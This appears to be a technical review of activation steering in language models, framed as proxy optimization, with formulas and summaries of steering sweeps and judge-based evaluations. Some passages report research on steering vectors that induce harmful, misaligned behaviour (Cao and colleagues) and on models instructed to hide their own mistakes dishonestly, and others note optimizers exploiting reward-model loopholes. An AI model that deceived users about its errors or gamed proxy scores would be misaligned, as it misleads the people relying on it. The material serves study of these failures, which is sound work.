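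The model in the example computes the same logits, the vector adds a known amount to each, and the mean true value falls only because of the mismatch over one word. If readers valued "yippee" at 1.2, the mean true value would rise at every strength. Gans (2026) proves the general version in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, which treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as exponential tilting. Tilting towards a reward that matches true quality never lowers expected quality below the original model's. If the reward mixes true quality with a spurious feature, the spurious part can dominate as the KL penalty weakens.

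The example also shows that the formula for KL becomes less accurate as α grows. With Var(r) = 0.30, the formula gives 0.09 at α = 0.75, where the actual KL is 0.13, and 1.37 at α = 3, where the actual KL is 3.92. At higher strengths KL levels off because it cannot exceed log 100, or about 4.6, which it would reach if the model always chose "yippee".

These figures are for a single token, but steering acts on every token. The KL of a whole answer is the sum of the expected KLs of its tokens. If each token contributed 0.13, a 100-token answer would have a KL of about 13, and best-of-n would need about a million samples to reach that. A steering strength that seems small at each token can therefore put a lot of pressure on the whole answer. The comparison with best-of-n is only rough, though, since equal KL need not mean equal pressure on the proxy.

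### How token probabilities respond to strength

In a real model, r has tens of thousands of values, and nobody writes them down in advance. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what these values are for a much simplified language model. Its vocabulary is divided into separate groups of tokens, one for each concept, and every context contains tokens from only one group. Each context has its own freely adjustable activation, and a single linear layer converts activations to logits. They assume that a token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of any other, and that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in its data exactly. They concede that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a neat set of words.

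Under these assumptions, steering with a difference of means is again exponential tilting, and the score of a token is its log-odds:

M(z) = average of log p(z | c) over contexts with the concept − the same average over contexts without it

If "joyful" has a probability of 0.02 after every cheerful context and 0.001 after every other context, its log-odds are log 20, or about 3. This score measures how characteristic a word is of the examples someone chose. It is a reasonable proxy for cheerfulness, but it doesn't measure whether the word suits the prompt.

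Most tokens then become more likely as α rises, reach a peak, and become less likely again. This happens because a token gains probability only while its log-odds exceed the current average, and steering keeps raising that average. In the three-word example, the probability of "glad" rises from 39% to 57% at α = 1.13, where the mean score passes 1, and then falls as "yippee" displaces it. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens within it. Only the tokens with the highest log-odds gain throughout, and in the limit they take all the probability. The α at which each token peaks depends on the context, so a steering strength that suits one prompt may be too high for another.

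As steering strength increases, the total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off without ever falling. So this model can account for text that narrows to a handful of extremely cheerful words, but if a trait score drops at high strength, the cause must be something the model leaves out.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also studied cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Near α = 0 it increases by about

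(α²/2) × the average of Var(M) over contexts

from which they conclude that steering "necessarily degrades global performance". The expression is the same as the one for KL, and for a good reason. If the original model reproduces its data perfectly, the increase in cross-entropy is exactly the average KL between the original and the steered distributions. Any change to such a model would increase it, including a change that everyone wanted, and so would steering along a random direction. The theorem therefore establishes that steering moves a model away from its training data, which is weaker than establishing that it makes the text worse for the person who asked for it.

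At very large α, the logits in the simplified model grow without bound, so the top tokens get all the probability. In a real transformer, the rescaling of activations makes the logits level off at values determined by v, and the probabilities may remain spread over many tokens. Beyond some strength, increasing α further therefore adds hardly any pressure.

### Eleven language models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, ranging from a one-layer, 9-million-parameter network they trained themselves to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics, mostly at a middle layer.

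The rise and fall of individual tokens appeared across models and concepts. At very high strength, a few tokens dominated, and they were usually related to the concept. Steering towards evil, for example, favoured words such as "horrifying" and "murderous". When the vector was added at an early layer, the dominant tokens had less to do with the concept. The tokens that took over had the most extreme log-odds after steering at the final layer, but not generally after steering at a middle layer. The formula that explains the rise and fall is therefore accurate only at the final layer, although the pattern also appears with steering at middle layers.

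Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text also matched the prediction in every model, forming a U around zero steering strength and leveling off at large strengths in both directions.

The prediction of an S-shaped curve for concept probability was less well supported. The estimates came from 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each strength, with another model, Gemma 3 12B, judging whether the concept was present. The predicted shape appeared more often than not. Joy gave cleaner curves than lying. At some strengths the most likely next token was a punctuation mark, which led to degenerate text. The judge was also instructed to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a high concept probability in this experiment does not rule out gibberish.

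Misclassification by the judge caused one irregular curve. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the measured concept probability jumped early, dipped, and rose again. The early jump came from outputs with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had classified as evil. A stricter judge prompt, with examples of gloomy text that should not count as evil, removed most of the jump.

### What the algebra leaves out

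A sceptic can accept every formula so far and still deny that steering is optimization in any sense that matters. One reason is that the maximization identity holds for any displacement g, since the point h + g always maximizes g·x − |x − h|²/2. A random vector therefore also produces the optimal solution to a problem, and so does a hardware fault that corrupts one number in an activation. The tilting formula likewise holds at the output layer for any v. If every disturbance maximizes something that we can name afterwards, the fact that steering does so is no evidence that it is optimization in a sense that matters.

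The identity holds, but the objection leaves out where v comes from. Abdullaev and colleagues point out that their score is a known statistical quantity, the function that best tells two samples apart. In the linear case, this means that among all linear scores of a given size, the one along v has the largest difference in average between examples with the trait and examples without it. Someone chose this score before steering because it tracks the trait. Steering along a random vector maximizes that vector's score just as efficiently, but nobody chose that score to represent anything, so it has no target to diverge from. A Goodhart-style failure is therefore possible because v is a proxy, and the algebra adds only that steering pushes on this proxy efficiently.

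The sceptic also argues that steering, unlike best-of-n and reinforcement learning, never compares outcomes. It adds the same αv whether the last sentence was a good joke or a repeated syllable. The model does compare all the tokens in the vocabulary at the output layer, but the scores it uses are fixed in advance and don't depend on what comes later in the answer.

Best-of-n searches through whole answers, so it can find weaknesses in a reward model that nobody knew about, such as a high score for a sentence about a tornado in reply to a riddle. Output-layer steering can exploit only the errors in one fixed number per token, which makes it worse at finding loopholes. But a reward model that scores the whole answer may also give obvious nonsense a low score, and best-of-n will then avoid it. Fixed steering can't, because it applies the same numbers whatever the answer turns out to be.

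Another objection is that people steer at a middle layer, and the altered activation then passes through many nonlinear layers, so the change in a logit is no longer proportional to α. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) derive an upper bound on the resulting KL by splitting the change in the logits into a part proportional to α and a remainder that comes from the curvature of the later layers. Since KL grows at most as the square of the total change, the bound contains terms in α², α³ and α⁴. At small strengths the α² term dominates, and tilting remains a good description, with r(z) now equal to the rate at which the token's logit changes along v. At larger strengths the α³ and α⁴ terms, which come from the curvature, dominate.

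One could still compute log[p(z)/p₀(z)]/α after steering and call it the reward that steering maximized, but this reward would change with α, so the objective would again be named after the fact. The mean score would also no longer be guaranteed never to fall, because that guarantee requires the same score at every strength. The case for treating steering as optimization is therefore strongest when steering is weak, and the failures occur when it is strong. Azizi and colleagues used weak steering to make models reason more briefly, choosing a strength that kept the KL divergence below 0.001. They shortened an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning on school mathematics problems by 67% with no loss of accuracy.

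The last objection applies even at the output layer. Tilting each token separately differs from tilting whole answers, which is what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at. Suppose a model gives equal probability to two replies, "Great question" and "Such joy", so that the first word determines the second. "Great" scores 1, "joy" scores 2 and the other two words score 0, which makes the average total score 1.5. Tilting whole answers at α = 1 gives "Such joy" a probability of 73% and raises the average to 1.73. Tilting token by token gives "Great question" a probability of 73% instead, because "Great" scores higher than "Such" and the second word is then fixed. The average falls to 1.27, which is lower than without steering.

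To avoid this, a method has to look ahead. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows what exact tilting requires in a simple case, where each token depends only on the one before. The calculation works backwards from the end of the sequence, so that each token gets credit for the rewards it leads to. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes an approximate version for controlling length, in which a trained network predicts how much text will follow each candidate token and the program tilts the probabilities by that prediction. A fixed steering vector at the output layer does not look ahead in this way. Entesari and colleagues note that even a separate, freely chosen vector for each position cannot in general reproduce the tilted distribution over whole answers.

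### Belief instead of optimization

There is a rival description of steering that does not mention optimization. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a language model as a reasoner that is uncertain which concept applies, for instance whether it is playing a psychopath or an ordinary assistant. Examples in the prompt provide evidence about this. Steering changes the prior belief, the one the model holds before it sees any evidence. If concepts correspond to directions in activation space, adding αv should shift the log-odds of the concept by the same amount for every prompt. Their full formula is

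log-odds of the concept = aα + b + γNˢ

where N is the number of examples in the prompt, b is the model's initial leaning, and a, γ and s are constants fitted to the data. The exponent s is less than 1 because each further example adds less evidence than the one before.

They tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five unpleasant or bleak personas, among them psychopathy, narcissism and a belief that life has no meaning. After up to 128 examples of a persona's answers, the model was asked whether it would make a given statement and answered yes or no. As α rose, the probability that it gave the persona's answer followed an S-shaped curve, as a constant shift in log-odds implies. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's average behaviour.

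The formula implies that steering and examples can replace each other. With the invented values a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and s = 0.5, the persona becomes more likely than not after 36 examples without steering, 16 at α = 1, and 4 at α = 2. In the experiments, the predicted and observed crossover points had a correlation of 0.97.

If this is what steering does, one might conclude that nothing is under optimization pressure. A strongly steered model would be overconfident about who it is supposed to be, and its failures would be those of a bad belief and not of an exploited proxy. But that conclusion requires belief updating and optimization to be different things, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) had already shown that in the relevant case they coincide. Their paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, starts from the standard objective of maximizing reward minus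 a KL penalty. The best possible model under that objective is

π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where β is the weight of the penalty. This is Bayes' rule, with the original model π₀ as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. It is also exponential tilting, with α = 1/β.

The two accounts coincide exactly when the reward is a simple yes or no. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a study of how reasoning models follow hints, proves this for a reward of 1 if an answer has some property and 0 if it does not. Tilting by a strength λ adds exactly λ to the log-odds of the property, and the result is the unique maximizer of λ times the average reward minus the KL. A shift of 2, for example, raises a probability of 10% to 45%. The constant shift aα that Bigelow and colleagues observed is therefore what an optimizer with a KL penalty would produce if it rewarded answers for matching the persona.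 Their answers were a single word long, so the difference between tilting tokens and tilting whole answers does not arise.

Bigelow and colleagues attribute the shift to the prior because the shift is the same for every prompt. But a reward that depends only on whether the answer matches the persona would add the same constant to the log-odds, and the sum does not show whether a term represents belief or reward. We cannot tell from their data which description is right, and perhaps we could not tell from any data of this kind.

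In the experiment on middle layers, the persona's answer was yes for half of the statements and no for the other half. A fixed score for each token would have pushed all the answers the same way, raising the match on one half and lowering it on the other. Since the average match rose nearly to its ceiling, the later layers must have turned the same vector into "yes" for some statements and "no" for others. The nonlinear layers that make the tilting formula inexact for tokens can therefore bring steering closer to tilting by the concept itself, which is nearer to what the user wants.

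Describing steering as belief updating also doesn't protect it from Goodhart's law. An update on misleading evidence can follow Bayes' rule correctly and still produce a wrong belief. Korbak, Perez and Buckley distinguish between specifying the wrong distribution and specifying the right one but failing to produce it. In steering, the fluent but far too cheerful letter to a widow would be the first kind of failure. Pushing an activation so far that the later layers produce repeated syllables would be the second, because no distribution reasonably tilted towards cheerfulness would make such text likely.

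Steering can also cause repetition without damaging the model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley show that without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single answer with the highest reward. They call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from a faulty reward, since it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Steering at the output layer approaches the same state, one token at a time, because a very large α amounts to a very small penalty. A model that repeats one cheerful word may therefore be maximizing a score that rates the word correctly. People also want variety, which a score for individual words cannot measure. Whether to call this a gap between proxy and target or a flaw in the objective is partly a matter of definition.

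Tilting also explains part of a pattern that Korbak, Perez and Buckley left unexplained. Earlier experiments had found that during training, reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of KL. For a small tilt, the average reward rises by about α·Var(r) and the square root of KL is about α·√(Var(r)/2), so the gain is about √(2·Var(r)) times the square root of KL. This explains why the two are proportional at first, but not why they should stay proportional as KL grows. In the three-word example, the gain at α = 3 is about 50% larger than this formula gives.

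The evidence for a constant shift in log-odds comes from a limited range of steering strengths (α). Bigelow and colleagues report it for α between −3 and 3 with three of the personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 with the other two. At larger values the behaviour no longer followed the curve, which they attribute to activations leaving the region where the model's belief is well defined. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

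## What happens to the output as steering strength rises

In May 2024 Anthropic let the public try a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with one internal feature turned up. The feature is a pattern of activity that normally appears when the model reads about the Golden Gate Bridge or sees a picture of it, and turning it up is closely related to adding a steering vector. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the replies then began to focus on the bridge. Willison (2024), in a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for names for a pet pelican, and the model first suggested "Golden Gate", supposedly a good match for the bird's "striking orange color". The reply is fluent and answers the question, but it brings in the bridge when the question wasn't about bridges. Anthropic later described these early experiments as qualitative in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). They show that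 steering can exaggerate a trait in readable text, but not how often this happens or at what strength.

Researchers run sweeps, in which they steer the same model at many strengths and score the outputs. Once steering has an effect, there are roughly three possible outcomes. The trait may become stronger while the answer stays usable. The output may become a caricature, which still reads well but overdoes the trait at the expense of the answer. Or the text may collapse into repetition, fragments or nothing. We would expect a caricature from an exploited proxy, whereas any large enough disturbance could cause collapse. Most sweeps can detect collapse, but few can reliably distinguish a caricature from a usable answer.

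### 1.4 million steered answers

Fan and colleagues ran the broadest of these sweeps, which produced the ASTEER dataset. They steered three small models, with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts. A third of the concepts concerned the surface of the text, such as emojis or capital letters; a third concerned how the answer proceeds, such as whether it asks a clarifying question; and the rest concerned persona, topic or genre. For each concept, they computed one vector as a difference of means, from 50 examples with the concept and 50 without. They took a second vector from the weights of a linear classifier trained to tell such examples apart. They tested 45 strengths for the difference of means and 18 for the classifier, generating about 1.4 million answers in total.

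A judge model, GPT-5-nano, labelled each answer as understeered, successful or oversteered. Oversteered answers were those that failed to respond to the prompt coherently. As the steering strength α rose, the share of understeered answers fell steadily and the share of oversteered answers rose steadily, while the share of successful answers rose and then fell.

That hump was almost certain to appear. Fan and colleagues excluded every prompt-concept pair whose unsteered answer already counted as a success, so the success rate at α = 0 is zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that at the other extreme the output stops depending on the prompt, so it can answer the prompt only by accident. Any success in between produces a hump, so its height and width are more informative than its existence.

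It was not high. The table gives the percentage of successes for each model and vector.

| Model | Vector | All concepts | Surface of the text | How the answer proceeds | Persona, topic or genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Difference of means | 19 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Classifier | 11 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference of means | 22 | 12 | 30 | 27 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Classifier | 23 | 15 | 30 | 27 |
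| Llama-3.2-3B | Difference of means | 16 | 9 | 21 | 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Classifier | 18 | 10 | 25 | 22 |

These rates appear to average over all the strengths, including many far too weak or too strong, so a user who tuned α would do better. But with all concepts and prompts pooled, success was low at every strength, partly because no single strength suits them all. Some concepts went from understeered to oversteered within a narrow range of α, while others had a wide usable range. Changing the prompt also shifted the range, though by less. On Qwen and Gemma, the classifier's vector needed an α about 20 times as large as the difference-of-means vector did for a comparable effect. On Llama, it needed less than a twentieth of the α it needed on the other two models.

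Steering worked worst for concepts about the surface of the text. Fan and colleagues suggest that linear vectors capture such features less well than more abstract ones. Another likely reason is that some of these concepts specify an exact number, such as three bullet points. A vector that encodes bullet points can make the model write more of them but has no obvious way to make it stop at three.

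The oversteered label covers very different failures. One is the row of emojis in reply to the question about machine learning, which contains the requested emojis but no answer. Under the judge's instructions, gibberish and an empty reply get the same label, even if neither contains an emoji. ASTEER therefore counts a trait pushed to absurdity together with text that lacks the trait. A milder caricature, such as a correct definition with an emoji after every word, has no label of its own. The judge has some reason to reject it, because successful steering is supposed to feel natural, but the only label for a rejected answer that contains the concept is the one for incoherent text.

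Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the label from the model's activations over the first few generated tokens. It detected between 87% and 93% of the oversteered answers. For difference-of-means vectors, the first two tokens supplied more than three quarters of the information it used. Oversteering is therefore usually detectable from the start of an answer. Fan and colleagues think this is probably because excessive steering distorts activations in a distinctive way, which would fit the idea that the activations have gone off-manifold. However, the classifier's inputs also included α and the length of the vector, and these two alone predicted the label fairly well for familiar concepts. For unfamiliar concepts, they did clearly worse than the full set of inputs, so the activations do add information.

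### Scoring the trait and the text separately

If each answer gets only one label, we can't tell whether the trait itself weakens at high strength. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) scored each answer separately for the trait, for coherence, and for relevance to the question. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including capital letters, extraversion and the persona of Marie Curie, at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 gave the scores, each from 0 to 100.

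Coherence and relevance fell as steering strength rose, and approached zero at the highest strengths. The trait score rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then fell as well, though a minority of behaviours, mostly matters of format, benefited from stronger steering. At high strengths, the falling trait score therefore usually revealed the failure. The score was more misleading below its peak, where it was still rising although coherence and relevance had already begun to fall.

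Across all trials, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance, while two models prompted to adopt the behaviour averaged 78.6 and 82.4. For coherence, steered answers averaged 49.3 and prompted ones about 88. The comparison is somewhat unfair to steering because its average includes poorly chosen strengths, which understates what a tuned vector can do, whereas prompting has no strength to set too high.

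Bas and Novak report that steered models often ignored the user's question and turned entirely to the steered behaviour, and that their text became more repetitive. In principle, the scores can distinguish these failures. A fluent speech about veganism in reply to a tax question would score high for the trait and for coherence but low for relevance, while repeated syllables would score low for all three. But average coherence and relevance fell together, and averages do not show how many answers failed in each way. They can also omit some of the worst answers, because Bas and Novak treated a rating as missing when the judge refused or put little probability on any number.

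The damage varied with the behaviour. On personality traits, steering reached an average trait score of 90.8, compared with 87.9 for prompting the same model. On public figures, it reached only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but cannot supply knowledge, so a Marie Curie vector may change an answer's style without adding what she knew. The ranking of behaviours is less certain than the shape of the curves, because personality traits peaked lower than personas such as pirates in the sweep over strengths but scored much higher than them in the comparison with prompting.

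They also found that vectors built from more examples tolerated stronger steering, which they illustrate with a vegan persona. This is consistent with part of the decline coming from noise in the vector, which averaging over more examples reduces. But the raw difference between the averages also shrank as the number of examples grew. A shorter vector moves the activation less at the same α, so some of the extra tolerance may come from the vector's length rather than from reduced noise.

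Whether the trait score eventually falls seems to depend on the layer. For *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for methods of controlling language models, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B towards 500 concepts at an earlier and a later layer of each model. Stronger steering always made the answers less relevant to the instruction. The concept score rose and then fell at the earlier layers, but rose more or less throughout at the later ones.

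This fits Taimeskhanov and colleagues' finding that the words that dominate at high strength are less related to the concept when the vector is added early. Strong late steering may therefore tend towards caricature and strong early steering towards collapse, although Wu and colleagues did not sort the outputs this way.

### How much steering a larger model tolerates

Steering at a well-chosen layer and strength can produce large gains before the decline. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried to restore honesty or compassion in models instructed to be dishonest or dismissive. They used Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, both much larger than the models above, and scaled each vector so that α = 1 moves an activation by the average gap between good and bad examples. In the honesty test, the model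 is told that it made a mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. A judge model, GPT-oss-120B, rated the trait and coherence separately, each from 0 to 100.

The table gives the best settings for fixed steering, among strengths from 1 to 5.

| Model and trait | α | Trait score, unsteered | Trait score, steered | Trait score with good instructions | Coherence, unsteered | Coherence, steered |
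|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 4 | 24 | 75 | 93 | 94 | 89 |
| Llama, compassion | 2 | 25 | 78 | 81 | 88 | 87 |
| Qwen, honesty | 5 | 31 | 80 | 94 | 94 | 93 |
| Qwen, compassion | 3 | 20 | 71 | 83 | 91 | 95 |

At least by the judge's ratings, these are clear examples of a stronger trait in usable text. They are also selected examples, because Herbster and colleagues required each setting to keep at least 90% of the coherence of a model with good instructions. The honesty result is more convincing because the honesty judge had a record of what the model ought to admit, so a reply that merely sounded candid would not score well. The compassion judge had no such record and rated replies on a scale from cold to exceptionally empathetic, so a cloying reply might score very well.

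Stronger steering also made these models' text worse. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama towards compassion, its replies grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 once α reached 4. The limit was 1,024 tokens, so most replies must have run close to it, which suggests that the model had largely lost the ability to end a reply. Qwen's replies did not grow like this, but its coherence also collapsed at high strengths.

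The effect of a given steering strength also depends on where the program adds the vector. For honesty on Llama, α = 4 gave a score of 75 when the program steered every token, including the instructions, but only 38 when it steered just the reply.

A steering strength that works for single replies can be too high for a conversation. Herbster and colleagues had Llama, steered towards compassion at α = 2, talk for ten turns with a second copy of the model playing a distressed user. The share of four-word sequences that repeated within a single reply rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn, and coherence declined. A plausible reason is that the model imitates the repetition in its own earlier replies. Most researchers test steering strengths only on single replies, so they cannot detect this problem.

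The clearest measurements of text collapse in a larger model come from *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026), which studies vectors that make a model behave harmfully. In one experiment, the researchers varied the steering strength (α) on Qwen3.5-27B and had GPT-4o-mini rate the coherence of 313 answers from 0 to 100, with any score above 50 counting as a pass. All 313 answers passed at α = 1, but only 63 did at α = 3 and 4 at α = 5. Mean coherence at those three strengths was 94, 26 and 4.

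This coherence rating also covers relevance, so a fluent answer to the wrong question would score lower. But with a mean of 4, very few answers of any kind could have been fluent. One output at α = 3 opened with the same formatting marker four times in a row. At α = 5, the output for the same prompt opened with markers that normally signal the end of a text. Neither opening is an exaggerated form of harmful behaviour. Cao and colleagues added vectors at many layers at once, so their α = 3 isn't comparable with α = 3 at a single layer.

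### How combined scores create or hide a hump

Researchers often merge the trait and the quality of the text into one number, and the way they merge them affects the shape of the curve. In AxBench, a judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for how well it follows the instruction (I), and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

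If any of the three ratings is zero, the overall score is zero, so an answer must do reasonably well on all three. A high rating for the concept cannot make up for ignoring the question. The invented ratings below illustrate what happens as steering strength rises.

| Output | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Answer with a touch of the concept | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
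| Answer dominated by the concept | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Fluent text that ignores the question | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the fourth row, the overall score has risen and returned to zero, although the concept score has never fallen. This rise and fall comes from merging the three scores into a harmonic mean, which also hides the difference between caricature and collapse in the last two outputs. The harmonic mean is still a reasonable measure of usefulness, which Wu and colleagues wanted to compare, but the overall curve is weak evidence about why steering fails. The three separate scores are more useful for that purpose.

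AxBench can also hide the decline. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five instructions, chose the strength with the highest overall score, and reported the result on five other instructions. The headline figure therefore omits what happens at strengths above the chosen one. Even at the chosen strengths, steering with a difference of means averaged 0.24 out of 2, against 0.89 for prompting. The average would be 0.24 if 16% of the answers scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero. That split is hypothetical, but 16% is roughly in line with the success rates in ASTEER.

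Cao and colleagues instead used a cut-off, counting an answer only if it showed the harmful behaviour and passed the coherence test. The count was 1 of 313 at α = 1, peaked at an intermediate strength, and fell to 40 at α = 3 and zero at α = 5. Much of this fall came from the loss of readable answers. Only 63 answers were coherent at α = 3, and 40 of them (63%) were harmful. Cao and colleagues explicitly reject the reading that the strongest steering made the model safe again.

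A quality cut-off can also make a curve seem to rise without a decline. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered Llama-3.1-8B to ask a particular type of question about a topic, such as one about causes or alternatives. Stronger steering produced more questions of the intended type but lowered the score for fluency and format, which was out of 5. The main graph draws a line only through points that score above 4, and the results table gives the best success rate among settings that score at least 4.5. The graph still shows the lower-scoring points, unconnected, so a careful reader can find the decline. The judge also had to assign every output to one of seven types, so a badly garbled question about causes could still count as a success.

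### What small models and model judges leave uncertain

Text also collapsed in models with 27 and 70 billion parameters, so the basic pattern is not limited to small models. ASTEER's success rates are less certain to carry over to larger models. All its figures come from models with at most 3 billion parameters, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge may limit how far their results generalize. The much better results of Herbster and colleagues do not prove that larger models are easier to steer, because they cover two traits at carefully chosen settings, while ASTEER covers 150 concepts at every setting.

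AxBench offers a more direct comparison within one family of models. At the better of the two layers, difference-of-means steering scored 0.30 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 0.32 on the 9-billion-parameter one, while prompting improved from 0.73 to 1.08. This suggests that a larger model follows instructions better but is hardly any easier to steer, although two models are too few to establish a trend. Golden Gate Claude was a much more capable commercial model, but the example of the pelican's name is only anecdotal.

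The judges are a more serious limitation, because almost every number above depends on one. Fan and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5-nano, with three human annotators who labelled 600 answers. Agreement was 0.83, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is high, but gibberish is easy to agree on. Readable answers in which the trait is a little too strong are harder to judge, and we can learn little about those from a single figure for all answers.

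Bas and Novak warn that GPT-4.1 may score a trait higher when it is easier to detect, which would inflate the scores of caricatures. The trait score would then peak at a higher steering strength than a human reader would choose. AxBench has a related problem because its concept score stops at 2. A tasteful mention of the concept and an obsessive one can both score 2, and the judge can penalize the excess only if it also harms fluency or the answer to the instruction.

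Herbster and colleagues checked their judge by having it compare pairs of answers instead of rating them one at a time. The steering strengths ranked in much the same order, so the ordering is less likely to be an accident of the rating scale. But the same model made both kinds of judgement, so a bias toward excessive compassion would have affected both. They also measured how similar in meaning the steered replies were to those of a model given good instructions, using a numerical score that needs no judge. The similarity was greatest at about the same layers where the judge rated the replies highest, which supports the choice of layer more than the choice of strength.

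The cheerful letter of condolence would pass most of these checks, because a rating of how strongly a trait appears does not measure whether that amount suits the reader.

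## Steering curves set beside reward-model curves

A steering sweep and a reward-model experiment both produce a curve that rises and then falls. Most other features of the two graphs differ.

| Feature | Optimizing against a reward model | Steering with a fixed vector |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | Square root of the KL divergence from the original model | Steering strength α |
| Proxy | The reward model's score | The projection, or a judge's trait score |
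| Target | Gold reward | A suitable answer that shows the trait, usually rated for coherence and relevance |
| Proxy beyond the peak | Keeps rising | The projection keeps rising; the trait score usually levels off or falls |
| Position of the peak | Later with a larger or better-trained proxy | Varies with the vector, layer, concept and prompt |
| The fall | Gradual; under best-of-n, the original model wrote every answer | Often steep, ending in repetition or fragments |
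| The limit | The answer with the highest proxy score | Output that no longer depends on the prompt |

The horizontal axes of the two kinds of curve, α for steering and the square root of KL divergence for reward models, are proportional only when steering is weak. At very large α the logits level off, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, and so does the KL divergence. Steering graphs often end in a long flat tail, and part of that tail is there only because raising α further no longer has any effect. Plotted against the square root of KL, the same curve would end at the value where KL levels off.

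The length of the added vector is no substitute for KL either. Entesari and colleagues optimized steering vectors with and without a penalty on their effect on the output. Without the penalty, the vectors were 40% longer and their measured KL was 3.4 times as large. If KL were proportional to the square of the length, it would have only about doubled.

### One measurement for vectors and for training

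Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put steering and training through the same measurement. They changed Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B in three ways: with a steering vector, with LoRA (which trains a small correction to a weight matrix), and with local weight fine-tuning, which retrains the weights of one part of a layer. Each method adds something to an activation:

change in activation = α(ΔW·h + Δb)

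Here h is the input to the altered component, ΔW is the change to its weights and Δb is a constant. A steering vector adds only Δb, so it changes every activation by the same amount. With LoRA and local fine-tuning, the change also depends on h.

For each question they had a pair of answers, one showing the concept and one showing its opposite. A request for a restaurant review, for example, might come with a review that praises the food and one that condemns it. If the model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

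preference log-odds = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility log-odds = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Preference is meant to measure how strongly the model leans towards the concept, and utility its ability to write a coherent, relevant answer of either kind. If an unsteered model gives the praise a probability of 0.02 and the condemnation 0.08, its preference is −1.4 and its utility is −2.2. Moderate steering that swaps the two probabilities raises preference to 1.4 and leaves utility unchanged. Strong steering that reduces them to 0.0009 for the praise and 0.0001 for the condemnation raises preference to 2.2 but lowers utility to −6.9.

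In this test the model only computes how likely the prepared answers are and writes no text, so preference can be high even if the model's own output would be gibberish. Utility also falls when the model comes to favour a different, equally good review, so low utility doesn't necessarily mean that the output is bad.

Both definitions rest on an assumption that preference and utility are independent:

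P₊ = P(useful) × P(concept)

P₋ = P(useful) × P(opposite)

P(useful) is the same in both lines, and the probabilities of the concept and its opposite add up to one. Assuming that usefulness is independent of the concept is plausible for restaurant reviews, since praise and condemnation can be equally competent. It is false for letters of condolence, where a sombre letter is useful but a cheerful one isn't, however well written. A Goodhart-style failure can occur only if having more of the trait can differ from giving a suitable answer, and the independence assumption rules that out before anything is measured.

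### Three stages and a formula

Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility on questions about psychopathy and power-seeking and on ten concepts from AxBench. Preference changed linearly with α near α = 0, then the curve bent and finally flattened out. Utility was highest near α = 0, declined as steering grew stronger in either direction, and then levelled off too. In some cases slight steering raised utility a little. The curves for vectors, LoRA and local fine-tuning had very similar shapes.

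Their explanation is that ordinary activations lie on or near a surface, the activation manifold, and that later layers can reliably process only activations close to it. Steering moves an activation along a straight line, which sooner or later leaves the surface. They describe the loss with a "validity" factor, which is 1 where the line meets the surface and shrinks towards zero with distance from that point:

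D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

The constant α₀ is the strength at which the line meets the surface, L sets how far steering can go before validity drops much, and p sets how fast it drops after that. Positive and negative strengths have separate constants. The two measured quantities are then

preference log-odds = (kα + c)·D(α) + b

utility log-odds = c′·D(α) + b′

where k measures how well the steering direction lines up with the concept, and c, b, c′ and b′ are further constants. Preference thus has a term that grows with α and a factor that shrinks it, whereas utility has only the shrinking factor.

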